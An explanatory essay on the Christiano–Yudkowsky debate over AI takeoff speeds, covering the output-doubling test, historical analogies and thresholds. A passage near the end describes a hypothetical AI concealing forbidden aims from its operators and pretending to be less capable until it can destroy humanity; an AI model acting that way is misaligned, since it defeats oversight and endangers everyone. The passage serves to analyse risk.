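# Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" and Yudkowsky's 2021 point-by-point reply

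## The two texts, their authors and the terms they use

On 24 February 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* on his blog, The Sideways View. The essay is about how AI will go from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. Christiano expected the change to come gradually, with weaker AI systems already speeding up the economy before the most powerful ones arrived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for a sudden change since at least 2008, answered the essay passage by passage on 14 September 2021, typing comments into a chat channel while reading. The two argued later that night, and a transcript of the comments and the argument came out on 22 November as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021).

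In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains why the disagreement affects what people who worry about AI should do now. If the change is gradual, people will see that something terrifying is happening before the situation becomes desperate. Researchers can test AIs slightly below human level and see how they respond, and governments have time to act. But nobody will be in charge, because the outcome will depend on competition among many companies and states. If the change is sudden, most people will still think transformative AI is thirty years off when it arrives. Researchers will have to prepare safety methods beforehand, without trial and error, though whoever has the first system will control the process. So someone who expects a gradual change has more reason to work on steering governments and companies, while someone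 who expects a sudden one has more reason to get the technical details right in advance.

### Takeoff, AGI and foom

Takeoff is the period when AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work, unlike a program that only plays Go or predicts the shapes of proteins.

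Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, so that each gain speeds up the next. At present human brains supply most of the intelligence behind new technology, and the technology does little to improve the brains. An AI that does AI research can improve the intelligence doing the research. This need not involve a jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) points out that each step might be only a little faster than the last, but if growth sped up enough, people living through it could still find it much like a jump. Foom is Yudkowsky's word for very rapid recursive self-improvement to far beyond human ability.

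A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower everyone else. In Christiano's description of the fast view, the holder is whoever builds AGI, while in Yudkowsky's reply it is the AI itself, once it has foomed and designed its own nanotechnology.

Fast takeoff is the view that the most powerful AI arrives before weaker AI has transformed the economy. Christiano calls the opposite view slow takeoff and ties it to a test of how quickly world output doubles. Other writers use the terms "hard" and "soft" takeoff. The words "fast" and "slow" are confusing because speed and suddenness are different things. A forum post, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, is largely devoted to distinguishing a discontinuous takeoff from one that is merely very fast, since people often confuse the two. A reading group that discussed the essay in 2018 complained that Christiano's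 definition mixed three things: speed by the clock, smoothness around the human level, and whether the change happens in one place.

### The authors

Christiano led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback there, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, in 2021, and later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. By November 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for *Paul Christiano* (2026), he was head of the Alignment Research Center and had just joined OpenAI's board.

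Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risk from AI smarter than people. He and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025, which argues that everyone will die if anyone builds such AI. They were still campaigning on this a year later in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), written with Sabien.

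Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on more than the tone of their 2021 exchange suggests. Both expect AI eventually to improve itself explosively. Christiano wrote in the essay that AI able to develop better AI "will lead to runaway growth", and in the chat he described how AI might double the speed of the whole field, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. He thought they disagreed mainly about what happens before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, not after. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave fast takeoff, Yudkowsky's position, about one chance in three.

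Both also take the danger seriously. In the commentary, Yudkowsky twice interrupted an argument about economics to write, in capitals, that everyone still dies. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff but never thought that made it safe. In November 2026 he opened a lecture in Toronto by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, as Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026).

### The argument before 2018

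In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length in blog posts whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own abilities very quickly. Hanson compared AI to the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Many people improved many technologies over decades, each building on earlier improvements, and industrialisation did not happen at any single moment. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions would bring it to superintelligence within a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

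Hanson also expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains, an idea that has lost support as machine learning has outpaced brain uploading. Christiano took over the gradualist side of the debate without adopting this prediction. Gradualists expect AI's usefulness and effects to grow without large sudden jumps. Yudkowsky saw the similarity to Hanson's position as a mark against Christiano's essay, which seemed to him to come from "the same hostile universe" as Hanson's side of the debate.

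The volume of Hanson and Yudkowsky's collected posts also contains a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate and Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". In 2021 Yudkowsky kept referring to the report as the kind of argument he wanted from Christiano. In it, he tried to work out what returns a mind gets from investing in better thinking, using whatever evidence bears on those returns. His outline in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* lists the fossil record of brain size, the gap between humans and chimpanzees, the difference between faster thought and more thought, and the way larger human populations solve more problems.

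Yudkowsky thought that a trend that held while human brains did the research is weaker evidence about what happens when something else does it. His example was transistor density, which had been doubling about every year and a half. He imagined that minds running a million times as fast as a human took over the research. They would get through a year of thinking in thirty-one seconds, and through the time from Socrates' birth to Turing's death in under a day. He asked whether anyone would still expect their next generation of hardware to take a year and a half.

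AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, published an article on the subject, drawing on the history of technology, on 23 February 2018, one day before Christiano's essay. Katja Grace, announcing it in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), wrote that Christiano had had basically the same idea at the same time. The article measures a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same gain. By that measure, computer chess jumped by a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years on measures that people care about seemed to be rare, and the group had verified only around five. It then considered the reasons for thinking AGI would be an exception and found them uncompelling, "but not decisively so". The low base rate excludes cases where a measure starts from zero, as when a new invention first appears. The article treats these cases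 separately, and they are close to the ones Yudkowsky later emphasized.

### How the essay is built

Christiano first redescribes the disagreement and gives his test for slow takeoff. He then makes his own brief argument for slow takeoff, which is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. Most of the remaining text lists nine arguments for fast takeoff, and he begins nearly every entry with an answer of about a sentence.

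| Heading in the essay | Argument for fast takeoff | Christiano's answer in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Humans vs. chimps | A small evolutionary step brought an enormous gain in ability | Evolution was not trying to make chimps useful |
| AGI will be a side-effect | AGI will arrive while people are working on other things | People will see it coming and invest heavily |
| Finding the secret sauce | AGI depends on one missing insight | History offers few such cases, and AGI looks no likelier to be one |
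| Universality thresholds | Above some point an AI can keep learning to arbitrarily high ability | Designers will cross that point early, with weak systems |
| "Understanding" is discontinuous | Understanding clicks, from very little to nearly everything | He does not yet understand the argument |
| Deployment lag | Powerful AI will spread at once, where today's AI spreads slowly | Some AI in between will take an intermediate time |
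| Recursive self-improvement | AI that improves itself will run away from everything else | AI that is mediocre at it will come first |
| Train vs. test | Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so the first success can run in huge numbers | Someone else can train a slightly worse AI earlier |
| Discontinuities at 100% automation | Removing the last human from a process removes a bottleneck | By then humans will be adding a modest amount, not holding the process back |

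At the end of "Takeoff speeds", Christiano considers whether nine weak arguments for fast takeoff might add up to a strong one. He thinks they don't, because each is consistent with continuous change and so none counts against it. His conclusion therefore depends partly on the essay's structure, which starts by assuming gradual change and requires the arguments for fast takeoff to overturn that assumption. Yudkowsky objected to this structure and asked what readers would think of an essay that assumed fast takeoff and rebutted the arguments for slow takeoff one at a time. This is a fair objection to how Christiano treats the nine arguments, but it doesn't address his opening argument, which Yudkowsky attacked separately.

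Christiano suspected that his list either left out the real intuitions behind fast takeoff or stated them badly, and he asked people who held those intuitions to explain where they came from.

### Three years without a full reply

The essay and the AI Impacts article *Will AI See Sudden Progress?* moved opinion among people working on AI risk. When users of LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, nominated the best posts of 2018, one wrote that the AI Impacts article had shifted them "quite strongly towards continuous takeoff", though from a position of ignorance. Another ranked Christiano's arguments among the most important conceptual progress in AI safety of the previous few years. These comments come from a few readers who liked the work enough to nominate it, so they are weak evidence of how far opinion moved overall.

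MIRI's immediate response was a short 2018 post, *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, which collected a few remarks by Soares and Yudkowsky with a warning that they were not a proper response to Christiano or Grace. In 2019 a LessWrong user asked where the rebuttals were. Someone pointed to an earlier discussion, but the user reported finding mostly clarifications, disputes over terminology, and intuitions without supporting arguments.

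Rob Bensinger of MIRI then replied, acknowledging that people at MIRI were the most prominent proponents of fast takeoff. He said they had not had time to write a thorough answer, because their views had many parts to explain and MIRI was trying to keep its researchers on technical work. He asked readers not to take the silence as agreement, and not to put off their own thinking until Yudkowsky published something. A further question on the AI Alignment Forum, *Responses to Christiano on takeoff speeds?*, was also a request for replies to Christiano.

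### The commentary of September 2021

Yudkowsky's reply grew out of a debate in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, about how hard it is to align AI and how AI systems gain abilities. Ngo asked him to respond to Christiano's essay. At 16:52 on 14 September Yudkowsky wrote that he might try "liveblogging" it, and he posted his first comment five minutes later. He pasted in a passage, answered it and moved on to the next, reaching the essay's last section at 21:31.

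In his reply, Yudkowsky catches steps that Christiano skipped, and he is quick with examples. He also dismisses some sections as irrelevant to his view and admits that he has no idea where one passage is heading. He does not set out his own case from the beginning, but refers the reader to the 2013 report. Near the end he complains that effective altruists will keep accepting essays like Christiano's however often he answers them. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has put much effort into AI risk. "I don't have the energy left for calm arguments", Yudkowsky wrote. Christiano later called some of this bluster and found it condescending.

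Yudkowsky's evidence included several systems that did not exist when Christiano wrote his essay, among them the language model GPT-3, the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 and the coding model Codex. Yudkowsky therefore both responded to the essay's reasoning and argued that events since 2018 were evidence against it, a claim that Christiano disputed.

Christiano joined the channel at 22:15 that night. He began by saying that Yudkowsky's views would have led to poor predictions for 2015 to 2020, and he offered to bet on 2025. The two talked until 00:15. The next afternoon Yudkowsky added a longer comment on what he now took the essay's main thesis to be.

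Bensinger edited the logs and posted them in *2021 MIRI Conversations* (2021), a series in which MIRI's researchers argue with people from other groups. According to MIRI's index (2021), the transcripts are deliberately raw. The commentary and that night's exchange make up the third of four conversations in the part of the series given mainly to Ngo and Yudkowsky. The next part is mostly between Christiano and Yudkowsky, joined by Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman, who work on forecasting AI. Those conversations began on 20 September, so Yudkowsky had already spent weeks arguing with Christiano when the commentary became public.

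Christiano and Yudkowsky resumed their debate in the comments under the published transcript, where Christiano repeated his offer to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology. After arguing at length over who should name a question first, they found that their odds clearly differed on whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school pupils, by the end of 2025.

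## What Christiano meant by slow takeoff

The first section of "Takeoff speeds" is headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Christiano located the dispute in the years before superintelligence, when the slow view implies more dramatic change. If superintelligence arrives in 2040, then on the fast view AI in 2037 is a set of useful products in an economy that grows much as it always has, while on the slow view it is already remaking the economy. Christiano concluded that under slow takeoff "AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner".

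Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous because it treats the date of superintelligence as fixed. Beliefs about how AI's abilities grow also affect when people expect superintelligence. Those who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later, so, counting from 2021, they usually expect the large effects later too. On the graph Yudkowsky thought correct, the slow curve starts to rise a little before the fast curve peaks, then climbs gently and peaks later.

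Yudkowsky was right about the word "sooner", which is accurate only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. A reader who took the heading as a forecast in calendar years would have attributed each camp's view to the other. But Christiano's claim was about the order of events, so an objection about dates doesn't affect it. He said AI would transform the economy before superintelligence arrived, whether that happened in 2030 or 2080.

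### The output test

Christiano stated his slow-takeoff claim in terms of world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces. He thought output growth was a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantages. He predicted that world output would double over a period of four years, and that this period would be complete before output first doubled within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on.

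Output that doubles in *n* years grows at an average of 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year, in four years about 19%, in two years about 41%, and in one year 100%. According to Astral Codex Ten, world output doubles about every 25 years, which is a little under 3% a year. Christiano was forecasting that world output would grow by an average of at least 19% a year for four years, more than six times the present rate, before it grew 100% in a single year.

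The table follows two imaginary economies. Both start with an output of 100 and grow by 3% in the first year. In economy A, the growth rate then doubles every year. Economy B grows at 3% until year 6, when its growth rate rises tenfold. The rate rises tenfold again in year 7.

| Year | Growth in A | Output of A at year's end | Growth in B | Output of B at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
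| 2 | 6% | 109 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 12% | 122 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 24% | 152 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 48% | 224 | 3% | 116 |
| 6 | 96% | 440 | 30% | 151 |
| 7 | 192% | 1,284 | 300% | 603 |

Economy A passes because its output roughly quadruples in the four years before year 7, the first calendar year in which it doubles. Output nearly doubles in year 6, and Economy A would still pass if we counted that as the first doubling, because output more than doubles over years 2 to 5.

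Economy B fails the test because its output grows only by a factor of about 1.4 in the four years before its jump. One of those years has 30% growth, but the economy would need three such years to pass. Christiano imagined that "merely very powerful" AI would produce growth of perhaps 50% a year, years before anything produced 100%. Two years at 50% would be enough on their own to pass the test.

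The eight-year and four-year versions can give different answers. Economy A's output more than doubles over years 5 and 6 together. If it had also grown at 3% a year before the table starts, its output would have risen by a factor of only 1.7 in the eight years up to the end of year 4. It would then pass the four-year test but fail the eight-year one, because its growth picked up too abruptly at the beginning. Most later discussion uses only the four-year version.

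Christiano later used a simple model to work out how fast AI can grow and still count as a slow takeoff. In the model, AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was a little over 1 and the total was about 101. Output therefore just missed doubling over those four years, and any ordinary growth in human output would have completed the doubling. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only 50, and the total has risen by only about half in the previous four years, so the takeoff is not slow. The limit in this model is therefore roughly a tripling every year, and even an AI industry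 that grew perfectly smoothly could exceed it. In practice, people and AI systems would probably produce more together than separately, which would slow AI's takeover of the economy and make a slow takeoff more likely.

Christiano meant the ratio of four to one to be strict enough that only growth more abrupt than any in the historical record would fail the test. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked this against estimates of world output going back to prehistory, counting only slower doublings that had finished before the faster one began, and found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and probably had not doubled in any earlier period of 24,000 years. Records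 from that far back are sparse, and Christiano accepted the correction but was sceptical of the numbers. At most, the invention of farming is a precedent for failing the test, and the Industrial Revolution is not one.

### Whether the test describes Yudkowsky's view

In the essay's fast takeoff, economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3000% "without stopping at 30%/year". Yudkowsky replied that he did not expect anyone ever to see 3000% growth. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody fell over dead within three seconds and AI turned the world into paperclips, the field's stock example of a worthless thing an AI might want to maximise.

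This corrects the essay's picture of fast takeoff, but the two men still disagree about how the test would turn out. Yudkowsky was willing to use it if an AI that consumed the solar system in a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. He said he would then be happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, and he thought there were far more reasons for this than he needed. His reasons concern regulation and how AI's abilities grow, and they don't depend on whether 3000% was a fair description.

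The test is awkward to bet on. Everyone would be able to see a four-year doubling of output, so Christiano could collect if he won. If Yudkowsky is right, everyone will be dead, so he could not collect and nobody could measure output. Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that the framing might still work if someone found a way to put a dollar value on whatever AIs build for themselves after wiping out humanity. That would save the definition, but it would not help anyone learn who is right before it is too late.

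Christiano saw this problem too, and late in the chat he offered a milder sign, world output growing by 10% in a single year "before doom", which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound after a pandemic year. He expected such growth to be hard to achieve but said it was possible under his model. If it clearly came from AI, he said, he would admit that events were starting to look like Christiano's forecast. Growth at that rate would still be only a start, since output would take more than seven years to double.

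### Plans for a world already in upheaval

Christiano cared about the test because it affected planning. He thought many people in AI safety imagined carrying out their plans for AGI in a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He expected extremely powerful AI to emerge amid "crazy stuff" instead, with everyone probably freaking out by then, and the essay called this an important fact about the strategic situation. A plan that relies on governments not having noticed AI, or on one laboratory being far ahead of all the others, might be useless in those conditions.

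Yudkowsky objected to the remark in brackets. He asked whether people would freak out the way they were freaking out about Covid. Eighteen months into the pandemic, he wrote, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, was still working at a leisurely pace, and nobody was scrambling to build more vaccine factories now that the rich countries mostly had their doses. He granted that the world was freaking out in a sense, but politicians were not even discussing the things an effective altruist would have done at once. He suspected Christiano of daydreaming pleasantly that some Big Thing would finally prove the worriers right and suddenly make all their favourite policies possible.

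Yudkowsky said himself that this was not an argument about fast and slow takeoff as such, and it doesn't contradict Christiano's forecast. Covid upset ordinary life almost everywhere, and governments still handled much of it badly. They could handle an AI boom just as badly while output doubled on the schedule Christiano predicted. The reply doesn't defend plans made for the world of 2018 either, because people who panic and do foolish things still change the conditions a plan has to cope with. It does weaken any hope that upheaval will bring sensible policy, and Christiano had some of that hope. He wrote that under a slow takeoff policymakers would have time to understand AI and respond. He also warned that they would have only a few years of very rapid change, and that people "could easily drop the ball" if they hadn't prepared.

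*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, a post written from the gradualist side as the pandemic unfolded, had already made Yudkowsky's comparison in more detail. It starts from the expectation that a slow takeoff would let people learn from earlier and smaller problems, let them act on warning signs, and give them time to agree that the danger is serious. Covid offered all three advantages, yet most countries had not applied the lessons of SARS, a related virus. Many wasted a month after the warnings of February 2020 when they could have been stocking up on protective equipment and tests, and as late as March some writers still claimed in articles that the disease was no worse than flu.

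The post's author called it "fairly speculative", and some readers thought a pandemic that spreads within weeks has more in common with a fast takeoff. The author replied that the scramble of 2020 was like a takeoff lasting months, while the low readiness before 2020, after years in which governments could have prepared, was like a slow one. I think the second comparison is more worrying for Christiano, whose case for optimism depends on what people do with the extra years. But the pandemic is only one case, and a familiar kind of threat. Many powerful people would also stand to make or lose money from AI that was visibly doubling the economy, which was never true of the risk of a future pandemic.

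### The quarrel over the word "slow"

Four years of 19% growth followed by a year of 100% would be the fastest economic change in history, and few people would call it slow. One early reader of the essay complained that "slow takeoff" suggested science fiction in which human-level robots have been walking around for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already used the phrase in roughly that sense. AI Impacts notes that in his book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate by Bostrom's definitions. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, includes a caution to students that Christiano's slow takeoff is "by no means" slow.

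Raemon, a LessWrong user, made the fullest complaint about the term in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon had for years taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time. Christiano expected both a smoother takeoff and a later one, which made the two ideas easy to confuse. Raemon thought the confusion had caused a lot of wasted argument on LessWrong, and worried more about its effect on policymakers. An official who hears that takeoff will be slow may conclude that there are decades to prepare, when the speaker means that the upheaval will start early.

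Raemon also gave a reason to expect a smooth takeoff to finish sooner. In a smooth takeoff, AI helps to build better AI throughout, whereas in a sharp one developers lose years of help because they make little serious use of AI in their own work until near the end. This gives Christiano's "sooner" a meaning in calendar time after all. It is compatible with Yudkowsky's point, which was about the dates gradualists usually believe in, because Raemon was describing how early use of AI would change the date, other things being equal.

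Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and objected to "continuous" and "discontinuous" only because people wouldn't bother with so many syllables. These words are better, but they can also mislead, because AI can improve smoothly on every benchmark while the economy hardly changes, and Christiano's claim is about the economy. Tom Davidson, who has modelled takeoff in detail, also considers "slow" a misnomer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he expects progress to be gradual, continuous and fast, with about three years between AI that could do 20% of jobs and AI that could do all of them.

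### Short timelines and the test

A slow takeoff is different from a distant one, but the two are connected because a slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, needs time. Before superintelligence makes world output double within one year, weaker AI must have spread widely enough to double it within four. Suppose the first one-year doubling begins in January 2031. Growth from 2027 to 2030 would then have to average 19% a year. If growth stayed at 3% through 2028, it would have to average 37% over the remaining two years, and if it stayed at 3% through 2029, output would have to grow by 83% in 2030 alone. The sooner someone expects superintelligence, the less likely they should think a slow takeoff is, even if they agree with Christiano about everything else.

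In the chat, Yudkowsky asked whether the prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose in 2025 instead of 2055". Christiano answered that it would be wrong if that meant a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to capture its energy, by 2025. Some of the assumptions behind the prediction would have failed, he said, and he wouldn't have much confidence in it. The prediction contains no dates, but Christiano's confidence in it depended on takeoff being a reasonable number of years away.

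The argument assumes that superintelligence speeds up the economy almost at once. If factories, permits or politics delayed that effect for several years, output might take four years to double after superintelligence arrived, and only later double in one year. That would satisfy the wording of the test but would not be what Christiano had in mind, since superintelligence would have come before the four-year doubling.

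Others connect the two ideas in the opposite direction, claiming that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* includes this claim in a case it associates with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The usual reason is that computing power accumulates during a long wait, so whoever finds the right method can immediately run it at enormous scale. Critics reply that developers could still greatly increase their use of computing power within a few years, so the same surplus might exist even if the discovery comes early.

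Even if Altman's side is right about computing power, takeoff could still be fast by Christiano's test. They claim that AI's abilities rise without a jump, but abilities can rise steadily and still outpace the rest of the economy. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes such a case. According to the article, few people now think an overnight foom is plausible, because experiments and training runs take time. But once AI can do AI research, the change could unfold over months and arrive "in a world that looks otherwise similar to today". That is much slower than the three seconds in which Yudkowsky expected everyone to die, but it would still be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

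## The main argument: a slightly weaker AI comes first

Christiano's own argument for slow takeoff starts from a general rule about inventions. For most things that people try to build, Christiano wrote, a slightly worse version is easier to work out than the real thing. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as good, somebody will build the worse version first. Laid out in steps, his argument about AI is this:

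1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would radically transform the world. Growth would be almost as fast, and military power almost as great, as with the incredibly intelligent one.
3. So the transformation will already have begun when the incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

By the same reasoning, the slightly worse AI will have a slightly worse predecessor of its own, and so on back to today's AI. Suppose, for illustration, that each version has 90% of the effect of the next. The version ten steps before the strongest AI then has 35% of its effect, and the version twenty steps before has 12%. The 12% version comes ten years before the strongest one if a new version appears every six months, but less than three weeks before it if a new version appears every day.

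The three steps don't establish which of these is closer to the truth. Christiano guessed in the chat that when AI systems matched people's output, they would take about a year, not weeks, to double their impact. He based this on the pace of progress in 2021, and it holds only if AI does not greatly speed up its own development before it matches people's output.

Yudkowsky granted the first premise, but thought it was often true in a way that didn't matter. He argued that people can always look back and find an earlier system that was slightly worse, but it may not have been the one whose exciting result persuaded a company's board to spend $100 million on making it bigger. He argued mostly against the second premise, which he called "a massively invalid reasoning step".

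### The historical record and nuclear weapons

Christiano thought his rule had "a great historical track record", and named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The largest conventional bombs of the Second World War held a few tons of explosive. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and nobody had built a bomb with the force of 1,000 tons the year before.

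Christiano didn't think this exception hurt his case, because there were strong reasons to expect it. Fission releases roughly twenty million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, and physicists knew before 1945 that a chain reaction either dies out or grows. He said he would be "pretty persuaded" if the arguments for a jump in AI were anywhere near as strong as those for a jump in explosives. His rule describes what to expect of a technology unless there is a good reason to expect something else.

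The essay names few technologies that followed the rule. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander added as evidence a graph of British output over the centuries. The Industrial Revolution is hard to find on it because the whole curve looks like one smooth exponential. The graph does little to support Christiano over Yudkowsky, who would also have predicted it because he too thought that output grows smoothly. Yudkowsky described output as something that "wants to stay on a track" even when sudden things happen inside the economy, and this was among his reasons for expecting it to stay on trend until the world ended.

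Evidence about single technologies bears on the dispute more directly. In a study that followed its 2018 article, AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that had produced large, well-supported jumps. These cases are informative, but the group looked for trends that might contain jumps, so ten in 38 is not the rate for technology in general.

A jump in some measure of performance can leave the thing people care about almost unchanged. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, threw shells far higher than anything people had launched before, but it had little effect on the war. Steady technical progress can also produce a jump in something people do care about, as it did with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The range of aeroplanes had been improving gradually for years, but the fastest crossing was by ship until a plane could carry enough fuel to cross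 the ocean. The record for the fastest crossing then fell suddenly.

### From technology to ability to effect

Yudkowsky objects that the phrase "slightly worse" conflates a system's technology, its capabilities, and its effect on the world. An earlier system might contain 19 of the 20 insights behind a later one, or 95% of the technology, but it doesn't follow that it is 95% as intelligent. Even if it were, it wouldn't necessarily have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. He complains that most of Christiano's essay tries to make this inference from intelligence to effect feel natural.

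Alexander illustrates how a smoothly growing quantity can have a sudden effect. In his example, an AI's effective IQ triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal about an improvement on some benchmark, and when it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. Anyone who later finds the right measure will see the same tripling in both years.

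The illustration only works if the tripling is very fast, though. If the same AI took ten years to get from 66 to 200, it would spend several years at the level of ordinary and then very able people, and it would already be doing a great deal of work by the time it reached 200. Christiano could accept that abilities matter more at some levels than at others, but he would deny that AI will cross the important levels in a single year.

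In the transcript he published with Christiano, Yudkowsky supports the objection with cases from the history of technology and business. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before the 1903 Flyer were not powered aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. A machine with most of the parts of a working aeroplane stays on the ground if the parts are arranged wrongly or the engine is too weak.

The Wright Flyer is a good example of a gap between technology and ability, though the gap is smaller than Yudkowsky made it sound. The brothers' 1902 glider had already flown more than 600 feet, five times as far as the Flyer's first flight of 120 feet. The Flyer is a poor example of a sudden effect, because that first flight lasted only twelve seconds and decades passed before aeroplanes took much traffic from ships and trains.

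While discussing AI coding assistants in the chat, Christiano made a general point that also fits the Flyer. He said that whether a technology arrives abruptly depends on whether people build the first version before or after it would be a really big deal. They usually build it somewhat before, and it becomes a bigger deal as they improve it. The Flyer gave people an entirely new ability in 1903, but it was far too feeble to matter much.

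Yudkowsky's second case was the first atomic pile, which physicists built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in December 1942. He said that a pile almost able to sustain a chain reaction had existed an hour earlier. This is his clearest counterexample, because the almost-finished pile had nearly all the uranium and graphite but could do none of what the finished one could do. A reaction that falls just short of sustaining itself dies out instead of running slowly.

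Even here, the effects came years after the first working reactor. The Chicago pile produced about half a watt at first. The bombs took another two and a half years and an enormous industrial effort, and power stations took longer still. But the delay gave outsiders little warning, because the work was secret and most people first learned of it when a city was destroyed. If AI resembles the pile, its effects could come a few years after the first working system and still surprise almost everyone.

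Bitcoin and Amazon are weaker cases. Yudkowsky asked for a cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and did 10% as many transactions, and for an earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and was worth 10% as much as Amazon. He was right that nobody could name either. But Bitcoin itself handled very few transactions in its first year. Amazon began by selling books online in the 1990s, and some years before 2021 it was worth 10% of its 2021 value.

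The question about Amazon is about which company gets the money. A slightly better shop can take nearly all the customers in a market, so its nearest rival may be worth very little even though online shopping has grown steadily. Yudkowsky came close to granting this later in the commentary. He repeated that no company had built 90% of Amazon's website and been worth 10% as much, but said that whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to their greatest achievement. Christiano's forecast was about the AI industry and the world economy, so one company taking all the profits would not refute it.

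The argument would be harder to defend if the winning company could overpower everyone else. Amazon's lead over its rivals did not give Jeff Bezos the power to dissolve the United States Army. If a small lead in AI could give its holder that much power, the industry's steady growth beforehand would do little to protect the companies and governments that lost.

Yudkowsky also wrote that he had trouble thinking of any clear case in which a design with 95% of the technology produced even 10% of the effect. He went too far here, because last year's processor, car or container ship has most of this year's technology and does most of the same work. His examples are all either the first of their kind or the one winner in their market. The dispute is therefore partly about whether the AI that transforms the world will be the first of its kind or the latest in a series.

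### Aims that pay only above a threshold

Yudkowsky also argues that a small difference in ability can have a large effect by changing an AI's strategy. If an AI wants to do something its operators would forbid, but can conceal only 95% of the meaning of its actions, it will do nothing suspicious, rather than 95% of the forbidden action, because it expects to get caught. Once it is very sure it can conceal everything, it will act. Its behaviour may therefore change completely after a small improvement in ability, perhaps over two hours.

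He thought people would have similar reasons to wait. Suppose a company's AI can design microscopic factories, but not ones that could do whatever would make the world safe. A demonstration would bring the company unwelcome attention without achieving its aim, so it keeps quiet until the AI improves. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a numerical example of an AI doing the same. If its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that destroys humanity, its best plan is to wait a year and pretend to be less capable than it is.

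The world's reaction can have a threshold too. Yudkowsky pointed out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 could happen without a smaller attack first, such as someone flying a small plane into a building and killing a hundred people. If there had been one, governments would not have responded with a proportionate fraction of what they did after 11 September.

How much a small difference in reliability matters depends on the kind of task. Suppose a hypothetical AI works through a task in steps that succeed or fail independently, and one failure ruins the whole task. At 99% reliability per step, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 95%, it completes a 100-step task less than 1% of the time, but a 10-step task 60% of the time.

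The last column gives the average number of steps the AI needs to finish a 100-step task if a person checks the work after every ten steps, catches every mistake, and has the AI redo those ten steps until they are right.

| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps, unchecked | Steps needed for 100, checked every 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 167 |
| 96% | 66% | 1.7% | 150 |
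| 97% | 74% | 4.8% | 136 |
| 98% | 82% | 13% | 122 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 111 |

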